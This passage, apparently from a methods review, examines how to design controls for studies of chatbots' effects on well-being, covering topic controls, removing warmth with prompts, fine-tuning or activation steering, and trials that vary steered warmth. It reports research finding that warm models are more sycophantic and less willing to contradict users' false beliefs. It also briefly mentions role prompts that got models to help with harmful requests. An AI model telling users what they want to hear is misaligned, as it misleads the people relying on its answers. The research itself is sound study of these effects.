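Immediately after the conversation, well-being was 0.09 points lower in the advice groups than in the control group, which had discussed hobbies, on a score that combined several questionnaires. This supports the claim that people felt better after discussing hobbies than after discussing problems, but it cannot show that discussing problems did any harm, because Luettgau and colleagues report that talking about hobbies temporarily raised well-being. If a hobby chat raised it by 3 points and an advice session by 2, advice would appear to lower well-being by 1 point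 even though it had helped. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the difference as a temporary reduction caused by advice.

By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from 0.07 points in favour of the control group to 0.04 in favour of advice. Well-being had returned to roughly its starting level in both groups, so a lasting benefit from either conversation seems unlikely. A third group with no conversation could have tested this, since well-being might have fallen over those weeks without one.

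The order of events may also have mattered. Everyone chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it before the random assignment. This kept the groups comparable, because people who want to discuss their health may differ from people who want to discuss their career. But someone who had just answered questions about a troubled relationship might then have to talk about gardening. Some people may have been relieved and others disappointed, and either reaction would affect the comparison.

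The trial's comparisons among the eight advice groups are easier to interpret. In half of these groups, the model had each participant's questionnaire answers and other personal details. Participants in those groups followed its advice slightly more often than those in the other half (77.7% compared with 73.6%), and their well-being at follow-up was 0.05 points higher. Because all eight groups discussed personal problems, the pleasantness of hobbies cannot explain this difference.

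Comparing conversations on different subjects is even riskier without random assignment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who had emotional conversations with an AI ended with relatively poor well-being, but the researchers had not randomly assigned them to that part of the project.

### Four weeks of personal and impersonal talk

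The MIT and OpenAI trial mentioned earlier varied the subject over a much longer period. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups, all of which used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day over four weeks. The groups covered every combination of three ways of communicating and three types of conversation. People used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They discussed set personal topics, such as what they felt grateful for, set non-personal topics, such as the influence of historical events on technology, or anything they liked.

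The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, they reported that participants were less lonely on average after the study, especially those who had used the engaging voice, but that longer daily use was associated with worse outcomes.

The average fall in loneliness is weak evidence that chatbots help. Every group talked to a chatbot, so regression toward the mean or the routine of a four-week study could account for the fall.

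The researchers used the open-ended group as the reference for the other two in their statistical models. In their commentary *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, Ophir and colleagues criticise this choice and recommend using the non-personal group as a placebo instead. If the open-ended group spent half its time on personal matters, and the effect of personal talk were proportional to its amount, comparing the personal and open-ended groups would show only half the effect, and the trial would need four times as many people to detect it. The open-ended group is still useful for studying how restricting conversation topics would change what people experience when they use a chatbot as they please.

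When Ophir and colleagues treated the non-personal group as the placebo, they found little sign that personal conversations were harmful. Contact with other people declined less in the non-personal group, but the trends for loneliness, dependence and problematic use were worse there. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and all were tiny. In a later revision of their paper, Fang and colleagues no longer found significant effects of the subject of conversation or the voice on the four outcomes. With roughly 330 people per type of conversation, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.2 or more, so smaller ones remain possible.

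Ophir and colleagues also point out that the trial did not randomise how long people chatted. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Lonely people may have chosen to talk more, so the link between heavy use and poor outcomes does not show that heavy use caused the poor outcomes. Letting people choose how long to chat also makes attention less well matched between conditions, since people may spend longer on subjects they enjoy.

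The commentary nevertheless treats the fall in loneliness as the trial's main finding and links it to the known benefits of expressing emotions and feeling heard. But if personal disclosure had caused the fall, loneliness should have fallen more in the personal group than in the non-personal one, and the revised analysis found no significant difference.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used data from the same trial to study whether people would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Over the month, preferences shifted from humans toward AI, but only when conversations turned personal. Time with the chatbot alone was therefore not enough to produce the shift. This inference is strongest for the groups with set topics, because people in the open-ended group chose how personal to be.

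### Journals, word games and human partners

Researchers can also match time and attention without a chatbot in the control group. Each alternative keeps a different part of the conversation.

| Control | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic chat | Time, typing, replies from a model | Subject, self-disclosure, hope |
| Journal on the same subject | Subject, typing, self-disclosure | Replies, and often time and novelty |
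| Word games | Time, daily routine, working with words | Subject, self-disclosure, replies |
| Chat with a human on the same subject | Time, typing, subject, being answered | What the partner says and who people think it is |

Unlike an off-topic chat, a journaling control keeps the subject and removes the replies. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people in both the chatbot and journaling groups began by writing a response. In the chatbot group, the chatbot then answered and the conversation continued. The study found that talking to the chatbot improved people's momentary well-being. Because the conversation added further writing as well as replies, a journaling group would need extra prompts to match the time.

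*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial that Soh and colleagues ran first with students and then with a larger online sample. Over four days, participants did the same career reflection exercises either with an agent based on GPT-4o or alone in a journaling program. People who had used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. Because both groups reflected on their careers, that reflection alone cannot explain the difference, as it might have if the control group had worked on another subject. But the trial does not show whether the agent exposed weak plans by asking good questions or undermined sound ones.

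Playing word games resembles a chatbot conversation much less than chatting about another subject does. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play text-based word games for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. They found no significant overall effect of the chatbot on social health or relationships.

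If Replika had produced a benefit, the cause would have been unclear, because the chatbot differed from the games in its replies, subjects and apparent personality. A null result is more informative when the conditions differ in so many ways, since none of the differences had a noticeable effect. But with about 90 people per group, the trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting only effects of about d = 0.4 or larger.

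A human partner lets researchers compare AI with the help people might otherwise seek. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather share it with a human or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of preference. The human listeners were other participants, who received the same instruction as the AI to be supportive and empathetic. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

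Among the 944 people in the analysis, only those who had chosen an AI rated its support as better than a human's. The average difference between ratings of human and AI support therefore depends on how many people in the sample wanted each. A trial that recruits through an advertisement for a chatbot will probably attract people who like the idea, so many of those assigned to a human control group will not get the kind of support they wanted.

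Participants also knew who their partner was, so the comparison doesn't separate the quality of the replies from people's feelings about the source. Because the human listeners were strangers recruited for the study, the results are weak evidence about talking to a friend or a therapist.

### When to change the subject

An off-topic chat is the right control if the experiment tests whether the content of a conversation produces the effect, and if the substitute topic is unlikely to influence the outcome. Experiments on persuasion usually meet both conditions. Experiments on mood rarely meet the second, because a dull topic may bore people and an engaging one may cheer them up.

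As with a sham, researchers can pilot a substitute topic to see how much people enjoy it and how much they expect from it. They can also add an untreated group to the trial. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, an untreated group could have shown directly whether the advice lowered well-being or the chats about hobbies raised it.

An off-topic control chat cannot show whether the manner of the replies matters. Suppose the company from the earlier example compared lonely adults who talked to its warm chatbot about their loneliness with others who talked to the same chatbot about films. Both groups would receive warm replies, so a difference in outcomes could show the value of discussing loneliness, but similar outcomes would not mean that warmth doesn't help. To test warmth, the company has to keep the subject the same and change how warmly the chatbot replies.

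## How can warmth or persona be removed from a model while the rest stays the same?

A company that wants to test the effect of its chatbot's warmth needs an ablated-persona baseline, which is the same chatbot without the warmth. System prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering can all produce one, but any of them might change other things too. Researchers also have to decide how a model without warmth should sound.

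### Three tools for changing a model's manner

The quickest way to add or remove warmth is with a system prompt. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) told models to address users "as if you were their closest and most supportive friend". They asked for empathy, reassurance and an informal style, and told the models to change only how they communicated. Researchers can remove the warmth by leaving out the prompt or replacing it.

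A model may react to more than the trait a prompt describes. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, gave two models a warm prompt based on the one by Ibrahim and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 73% with a minimal prompt to 62% with the warm one. Llama-3.1-8B became worse at medical reasoning (from 43% to 22%) but much better at school mathematics (from 39% to 65%). Warmth is unlikely to have caused the improvement in mathematics, and the researchers suggest that the prompt's detailed instructions helped the model structure its reasoning.

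Fine-tuning changes a model's manner by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the model needs no instruction to be warm. Researchers collect ordinary conversations, rewrite the model's replies in the desired style and train the model to produce the rewritten versions. The model may also learn whatever else the examples have in common, such as their length or format, and may lose skills that the examples do not require.

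Activation steering works inside the model. At each stage of its computation, called a layer, a model represents the text as long lists of numbers known as activations. Researchers find and use a direction for warmth in four steps:

1. Write pairs of system prompts, one asking for warmth and the other for a neutral manner.
2. Put the same questions to the model under both prompts and record the activations at one layer, averaged over each reply.
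3. Subtract the neutral average from the warm average. The result is the steering vector, v.
4. Remove the prompts and add the vector to the activations, h, while the model answers new questions:

h′ = h + λv

The strength λ sets how much of the steering vector is added. A positive value amplifies the trait, a negative value suppresses it, and zero leaves the model unchanged. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for warm replies and (3, 1) for neutral ones. The steering vector would be the difference, (2, 1), and adding it at λ = 0.5 would turn an activation of (4, 3) into (5, 3.5).

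Chen and colleagues automated this procedure in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. The method uses five pairs of prompts and 20 questions to produce 200 replies for each trait (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, *Steering at the Source*, 2026). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that steering with a negative strength can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. Researchers can also take the direction from a fine-tuned model, as *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) does using the difference between a model's activations for bad and good medical advice.

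A steering vector captures every difference between the two sets of replies used to make it. If the warm replies were also longer or vaguer, the vector may make the model long-winded or vague as well as warm. The two sets therefore need to match in everything but warmth.

| | System prompt | Fine-tuning | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the dose | Rough, through wording | Through the examples and the amount of training | Fine, through λ, after calibration |
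| Typical side effects | Reactions to the prompt's length and detail | Lost skills, habits copied from the examples | Garbled text at high strength |
| Resistance to users | Lowest, since users can ask for another manner | Higher, since there is no instruction to contradict | Probably highest, since the change applies throughout the reply |
| Access required | Any chat model | The weights or a fine-tuning service | The model's activations |

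A participant who tells a warm chatbot to be brief and businesslike may undo the treatment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes steering as harder for participants to override than a prompt. Its trials with people varied the steering strength, λ, from −1 to +1.

Instructions can still influence a steered model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted models to play characters willing to help with harmful requests. Keeping the activations close to those of each model's usual character reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% but did not eliminate them.

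### Calibrating a steering vector and testing its side effects

The same value of λ can produce different doses in different models or for different traits. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of AI-written and AI-graded school answers, used a strength of 2.0 for every model, but the traits may not have been equally strong in the models' answers.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, calibrated steering strength against behaviour, using a trained controller rather than one fixed vector. They tried several strengths on ten questions per trait, had another model score the trait in each reply from 0 to 100, and fitted a curve to the results. They used the curve to choose the strength for a desired score, then tested that strength on ten new questions. In one model, a score of 60 required a strength of 1.22 for malice, 0.87 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear)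 and 0.61 for making up facts.

Calibration worked fairly well within its range. When Jin and colleagues requested sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 from Qwen3-8B, they obtained averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. But the controller could reach only 56 of the 84 scores they requested across three models and seven traits. Researchers who want to compare warm and neutral versions of several models should therefore match measured warmth rather than λ.

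Strong steering can also make text incoherent, which would be a serious incidental factor in an experiment on warmth. Users might dislike a steered chatbot because it rambles, or a model might give wrong answers because it can no longer complete a chain of reasoning.

Standard tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's text. Izawa and colleagues steered two models towards and away from six traits. For five of the traits, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5%, even when the steering was strong enough to make the models' text incoherent. Perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the unsteered model, did not reliably detect the damage either. Fluency therefore has to be judged from the replies themselves, either by people or by a model whose judgements people have checked.

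Coherence also fell sooner and more steeply when the researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it, so versions at λ = +1 and λ = −1 may differ in fluency as well as warmth. Izawa and colleagues reduced the problem by steering only three attention heads, small components that carry information between words, instead of everything at that layer.

Another control replaces the warmth vector with a random vector. Researchers scale the random vector to the same length and add it at the same layer with the same λ. In the two-number example, (−1, 2) is as long as (2, 1) but at right angles to it, so it would change the activations by the same amount without adding warmth. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a random vector is almost always close to a right angle with the warmth vector. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors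 at right angles, is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

Suppose steering towards warmth raises a model's error rate by 8 points, and 20 random directions raise it by 2 points on average. The size of the disturbance then doesn't explain about 6 of the 8 points. Warmth may not explain them either, because a model may be more sensitive to any meaningful direction than to a random one. A vector for an unrelated trait, such as formality, would be a stricter control if researchers built it the same way and scaled it to the same length.

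### Why an unprompted model is not neutral

Developers train chat models to play a character, the helpful assistant. The obvious baseline, a model without any persona instructions, therefore still has a persona.

Lu and colleagues looked for this character in the activations of three models. They had each model answer 240 questions as itself and in 275 roles, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and bards. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. On the main direction, fantastical characters were at one end and professional roles at the other. The default assistant was 3% of the range away from the professional end. On the other directions they examined, it was well inside the range.

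The default character also differed between models. In Llama 3.3 70B, its closest traits included patient, diplomatic, generous and supportive, while in Gemma 2 27B they included calm and methodical. A researcher who removed a warm prompt from the Llama model would probably still have a fairly warm chatbot, so the comparison would measure the effect of extra warmth. The same experiment with Gemma might give a different result because its baseline was cooler.

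An unprompted model may not keep the same character throughout a conversation either. Lu and colleagues tested three models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI systems playing the users. The models stayed close to their assistant character when discussing coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A control chatbot for lonely adults might therefore move away from this character when users confide in it.

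The researchers limited this drift with a technique they call activation capping, which acts only when the activations pass a threshold. The same idea could put a ceiling on warmth in a control chatbot:

h′ = h − v · max(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the warmth vector scaled to length 1, h·v measures how far the activation lies in that direction, and τ is the ceiling. Capping would leave an already neutral reply unchanged, whereas subtracting a fixed amount could make it sound cold. Lu and colleagues tested capping on the assistant character, not on warmth, so researchers would first have to check that it works for this purpose.

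In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of five versions of a film-recommendation chatbot based on GPT-4o. Three versions used different kinds of humour (aggressive, friendly or self-deprecating), one was serious, and the control had no personality instructions. The analysis included 172 people.

Users rated the control's sense of humour 2.48 on average, close to the serious version's 2.65 and below the three joking versions, which scored between 3.25 and 3.41. Satisfaction was nearly identical for the control (3.68) and the serious version (3.69). These two groups had only 31 and 35 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between them. Even so, the "no personality" version seems to have had a serious personality.

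Because the control was a serious assistant, the other comparisons don't measure the effect of adding a personality to a chatbot that has none. The aggressive version's satisfaction score of 2.77 was significantly lower than the control's, so adding aggressive jokes to this chatbot is probably a bad idea, but that result only compares an aggressive assistant with a serious one.

There are several alternatives to the unprompted model:

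| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | What the persona adds to the developer's default | The default has a character of its own, which differs between models |
| Plain prompt of equal length | What the persona adds beyond having detailed instructions | Even plain wording suggests some manner |
| Opposite trait | The whole range, for instance from cold to warm | A difference may come from either end |
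| Average over many personas | How far the persona departs from a typical one | The result depends on the list of personas |

An unprompted model is the right baseline for a company deciding whether to add a warm persona to an existing product. It is less suitable for testing a theory about warmth, because the warm version also differs in having a prompt. Detailed instructions may themselves have an effect, which would explain why Llama did better at mathematics with the warm prompt than with a minimal one. Testing a neutral prompt with as many instructions, on matters such as spelling and layout, would show how much of the improvement came from detailed instructions.

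Plain prompts are hard to write, however. As a baseline, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues used a "minimal" prompt with instructions to give direct answers and avoid emotional language. That is closer to a cold persona than to a neutral one, so the study's comparisons may slightly exaggerate the effect of warm prompts.

An opposite-trait baseline gives the largest contrast, which makes an effect easier to detect but harder to attribute. If a warm model makes errors on 20% of questions, the default model on 14% and a cold model on 10%, warmth accounts for only 6 of the 10 points between warm and cold, and coldness accounts for the other 4. Researchers need to include the default model to separate the two effects.

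Averaging over many personas avoids relying on one arbitrarily chosen persona. Lu and colleagues did this by defining the assistant direction as the default activation minus the average activation for all the roles that the model fully adopted. But those roles included ghosts and sea monsters, so their average doesn't represent a typical conversation partner, and users never interact with it. In an experiment on behaviour, researchers could run a few dozen realistic personas and average the results. This is cheap for tests of a model's answers but expensive for trials with people.

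### Does training a model to be warm make it less accurate?

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, and the results below come from that version unless stated otherwise. The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to make each reply warmer while preserving its meaning and factual content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

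They compared each warm model with its original on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. There were 125 questions on conspiracy theories and 500 on each of the other three topics. In some versions of the questions, the user also expressed an emotion, described a relationship with the model, said how much was at stake or stated a false belief.

| Questions | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
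|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| Average, adjusted for task and model | 7.43 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11 |
| User states a false belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 |

Warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user stated no belief, so stating a false belief added only about 4 points to the 11-point gap. Those 4 points are a better estimate of how much warmth training increased sycophancy than the full 11.

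In the abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report that errors increased by 10 to 30 percentage points, which is more than the average of 7.43. They do not explain in the article how they obtained this range, but it probably describes the worst combinations of model, task and situation. It does not seem to apply to every model, because in a chart of three of the models, the scale extends to a loss of about 25 points for Qwen-32b but only about 6 for GPT-4o. The average summarizes the experiment better, and the range is at most a guide to how large the losses can be.

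The original models alone are a weak baseline because, unlike the warm models, they had no extra training of any kind. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore ran several more comparisons.

The researchers first checked whether the training had damaged the models in general. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates to the originals. A general loss of ability or safeguards is therefore unlikely to explain the larger models' results. The training could still have caused damage that appears only in free-text answers, which the four main tasks required and MMLU did not.

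The warm models also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained more errors. When the researchers adjusted for length, the effect of warmth training fell only slightly, from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Errors fell by 0.32 points for every 100 extra characters, so the 143-character difference would account for about 0.46 points, close to the reduction they found. Length can therefore explain only a small part of the effect, at least if its relationship with errors is the same for warm and original models.

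In the most informative control, the researchers fine-tuned some of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) instead of warm. The 2025 version of the study did this with Qwen-32b and Llama-70b, and the *Nature* version added GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models across all conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them.

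If the conversations or the fine-tuning had caused the losses, the cold models should have become less accurate too. The control also makes it less likely that the losses came from factual errors introduced during the warm rewriting. According to the 2025 version by Ibrahim and colleagues, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any such errors would probably have carried over. Yet models trained on the cold replies lost little accuracy.

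The cold control also has weaknesses. Training a model to be concise and direct may improve its accuracy, so the difference between warm and cold models could exaggerate the harm done by warmth. The warm and cold versions of GPT-4o were also trained with different learning rates, which determine how strongly each example changes the model. The control did not include Llama-8b and Mistral-Small, the two smallest models.

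The researchers also made three of the original models warm with a system prompt instead of fine-tuning. Accuracy tended to fall again, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. The largest were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 points for Llama-70b, when users stated false beliefs. Fine-tuning cannot have caused these drops, since the weights had not changed. But the researchers compared the prompted models with unprompted ones, so some of the effect could come from the prompt's length.

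### An objection from a same-data control

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argue that the missing baseline is a model fine-tuned on the original replies, with their tone unchanged. This model gets the same extra training on the same conversations as the warm model, but doesn't learn an opposite manner as a cold model does. They enlarged the dataset to 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models, each with about 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on several versions of it.

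Three of their tests use the same question sets as Ibrahim and colleagues. Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

| Questions answered correctly | Before fine-tuning | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical knowledge | 64% | 59% | 59% |

The warm models scored about 6 points lower on average than the models before fine-tuning, which is close to the result of Ibrahim and colleagues. But models trained on the original replies lost just as much, so the measured effect of warmth on these three tests was about zero. The researchers attribute the drop to a mismatch between the long, varied conversations in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

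This is strong evidence that a fine-tuned model needs a fine-tuned control, but it does not show that the losses in the original experiment had the same cause. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models had also trained on these kinds of conversations and lost little or no accuracy. Extra training may harm small models more, as Llama-8b's lower MMLU score suggests, and the cold control included only the larger models. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also used nearly ten times as many conversations and tested misconceptions and medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions instead of free text.

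A second experiment by Shi, Mehreen and colleagues is less favourable to warmth than their title suggests. They fine-tuned the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. One version of the replies was always warm, while the other was direct, firm, professional or warm depending on the subject. Warm training hardly changed accuracy on the three tests above, but it lowered scores on a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. The models trained on varied tones scored higher, at 42%, 51% and 62%.

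That test had 125 questions, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance. The varied training also included firm replies to users who were wrong, so it taught more than when to be warm. Still, the results are compatible with constant warmth making some models less likely to contradict people, even if it does not reduce their factual knowledge.

The two groups also disagree about how to measure warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues used an automatic score that compares how likely a text is to follow phrases such as "My friend said" with how likely it is to follow phrases such as "The stranger said". Shi, Mehreen and colleagues found that in only 31% of cases did this score match people's judgements of which of two replies was more empathetic. However, empathy is not quite the same as warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues had people confirm that their fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

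An experiment could settle the dispute by training both small and large models on four versions of the same conversations: the original replies, a neutral paraphrase, a warm rewrite and a cold rewrite. The paraphrase is necessary because GPT-4o wrote the warm and cold replies but not the originals, and its rewriting may change their quality as well as their tone. Comparing models trained on the warm and paraphrased replies would estimate the effect of warmth, and comparing models trained on the paraphrased and original replies would estimate the effect of rewriting alone.

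## What happens to people when only the AI's warmth is varied?

In the steering trials mentioned earlier, people talked to versions of one chatbot that differed in warmth, while the range of topics and the time stayed the same. British researchers ran these trials between April and June 2025, with more than 3,500 adults in the two main trials.

### Five strengths of one vector

The researchers trained a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B on about 16,000 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair seeking a relationship with the user and the other avoiding one. "Warm" and "cold" are shorthand for the vector's two directions, but it also makes the model more or less personal, sociable and human-like.

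In a calibration study with 297 people, the researchers tested how strongly to steer the AI. Participants rated three ready-made conversations at different strengths, then held one of their own at a random strength between −1.5 and +1.5. They judged how warm, sociable and friend-like the AI was, how coherent it was and how much they liked it. The researchers then chose five strengths for the main trials: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

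They also checked whether users could change the model's assigned manner by asking. When simulated users asked it to act more like a friend or a tool, its score on a ten-point scale moved by less than 0.25 points at steering strengths of ±1.5. Scores for models with a persona in their system prompt moved by about 4 points, and the unsteered Llama also changed its manner on request. The researchers therefore based their main analysis on comparing the warm versions (+0.5 and +1) with the cold ones (−0.5 and −1), rather than with the default model.

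At steering strengths between −1 and +1, scores on most of 12 standard tests stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's. But steering also changed sycophancy, which rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. Although the trials used a narrower range, their warm chatbots probably still agreed with people more than the cold ones did. Some of the effects on people may therefore come from agreement rather than warmth.

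### A month of daily conversations

In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths and, independently, to a topic and to an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations. Half discussed their emotional and personal well-being, and the rest discussed British policy debates. The two memory conditions were also split evenly.

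This factorial design has 20 combinations, with about 100 people in each. In a shorter trial, 1,506 other people had a single session under the same range of conditions and answered follow-up questions five weeks later.

At first, people found the warm chatbots more engaging by 11 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank to 4 points over the four-week trial. The table shows other differences from the trial, in percentage points of each scale unless stated otherwise.

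| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over ("separation distress") | +6.0 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI seems | +11.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Mood during the sessions | +2.9 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | −0.02 (−0.10 to 0.06) |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) |

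The intervals for the health results are narrow, so a month with a warm rather than a cold chatbot probably changes emotional health by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. The comparison cannot show whether talking to an AI helps or harms people in general, because both groups talked to one. Memory also made no detectable difference to health, though it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend.

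The researchers relate these findings to a pattern from addiction research, in which people want something more while liking it less. They classified 23% of participants as showing this pattern because, over the month, they came to like the AI less but felt more separation distress. They estimate that one additional person shows the pattern for every 20 who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

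This classification is loose because it depends only on the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking fell slightly and whose distress rose slightly would count. People can also be sorry that something pleasant is over without depending on it. The stronger intention to seek AI companionship is better evidence of a lasting pull, since the researchers adjusted for people's intentions at the start. In the shorter trial, a single session with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on these intentions a month later.

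### What a dose-response curve adds

Because the trials used five strengths of warmth, the researchers could plot a dose-response curve, which shows how an outcome changes as the dose increases. Liking and attachment peaked at moderate warmth. The main comparison could not have shown these peaks because it averages the two warm strengths together and the two cold strengths together.

Three invented curves show how much an average can hide. Each gives an attachment score at steering strength λ:

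| Curve | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 50 + 10λ | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 15 |
| Peaked: 50 + 10λ − 10λ² | 30 | 42.5 | 50 | 52.5 | 50 | 15 |
| Accelerating: 50 + 10λ + 10λ² | 50 | 47.5 | 50 | 57.5 | 70 | 15 |

The difference between warm and cold is 15 points for all three. The squared term is the same at +1 as at −1, and the same at +0.5 as at −0.5, so it cancels out in the subtraction.

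The curves would nevertheless lead a company to different decisions. On the peaked curve, the warm versions average only 1.25 points above the default model, while the cold versions average 13.75 points below it. Making the chatbot as warm as possible would gain nothing. On the accelerating curve, the proportions are reversed, and the warmest version has by far the largest effect.

At the end of the four-week trial, participants could either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% chose it. Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth but also common at the coldest setting, so the lack of a significant difference between the warm and cold groups does not show that warmth has no effect. The researchers suspect that people at the coldest setting were curious how such a businesslike machine would respond.

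Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. A chatbot that avoids relationships can evidently put people off, so it differs from one that merely lacks warmth.

The exact position of a peak is uncertain because only five strengths were tested. About 400 people used each strength in the longer trial, so a comparison of two neighbouring strengths on a single measurement could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.2 or more. The text was also slightly less coherent at the strongest settings, which could have shifted the peak.

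To compare doses across models, the researchers had an AI grader score replies from 100 language models and the steered Llama for relationship-seeking. A company could score its own chatbot the same way to place it on the curve, although the chatbot might affect people differently from the steered Llama at the same score.

### Politics was not a neutral topic

The topic of conversation also had effects. People who discussed their feelings came to rely on the AI more than people who discussed politics did, by 8.6 points out of 100. They also ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.09 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.17). The researchers assigned topics at random, so these results are good evidence that the two kinds of conversation have different effects. If politics were a neutral control, the results would mean that emotional conversations with an AI do harm.

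The shorter trial suggests another interpretation, that a month of political conversation was beneficial while a month of emotional conversation had no effect. People who had discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than those who had discussed it once, by 0.16 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.25). For emotional conversations, the results after a month and after a single session were almost the same. The researchers describe emotional conversations as a possible missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

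That comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials. Adults who agree to 20 conversations may differ from those who agree to one, even if both groups come from the same pool of volunteers. People in the longer trial also answered the health questions in the same session as their last conversation, while people in the shorter trial answered them weeks after last talking to the study's AI.

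Chance may also have contributed. Together, the published differences imply that in the shorter trial, people who had discussed politics later scored about 0.08 standard deviations lower than people who had discussed their feelings. One conversation five weeks earlier is unlikely to have caused that gap, so perhaps half of the 0.16 is noise.

Still, politics is a doubtful placebo for emotional conversation. The AI argued for a policy each time, and participants may have enjoyed the debate or felt better informed. As with the earlier comparison of advice and hobbies, the longer trial alone could not show whether one topic harmed participants or the other helped them.

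### Warmth on a live platform

Participants in the steering trials were paid to talk to the AI on a fixed schedule. This kept attention equal across the groups, but prevented the trials from showing whether warmth makes people use a chatbot more. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, tested this on Agnes AI, a commercial platform that chats with users and makes images, videos, slides and reports. In December 2025, the platform randomly assigned 9,586 new users to a "relational" or a "non-relational" persona for 18 days. Both personas ran on the same model with different system prompts.

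Users with the relational persona started 8.1% more sessions, had 24.2% more exchanges with the chatbot and created 12.3% more files. These figures are less precise than the main analysis suggests, because it used Poisson regression, whose standard errors are reliable only if the variance of a count is about equal to its mean. For the number of exchanges, the variance was about 160 times the mean because a few users were extremely active.

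Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with linear regression, which does not make this assumption, and the average effects remained significant. In this analysis, the relational persona added 2.3 exchanges per user, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 4.0. Users with the other persona averaged about 9.6 exchanges, so the increase could be from 7% to 41%.

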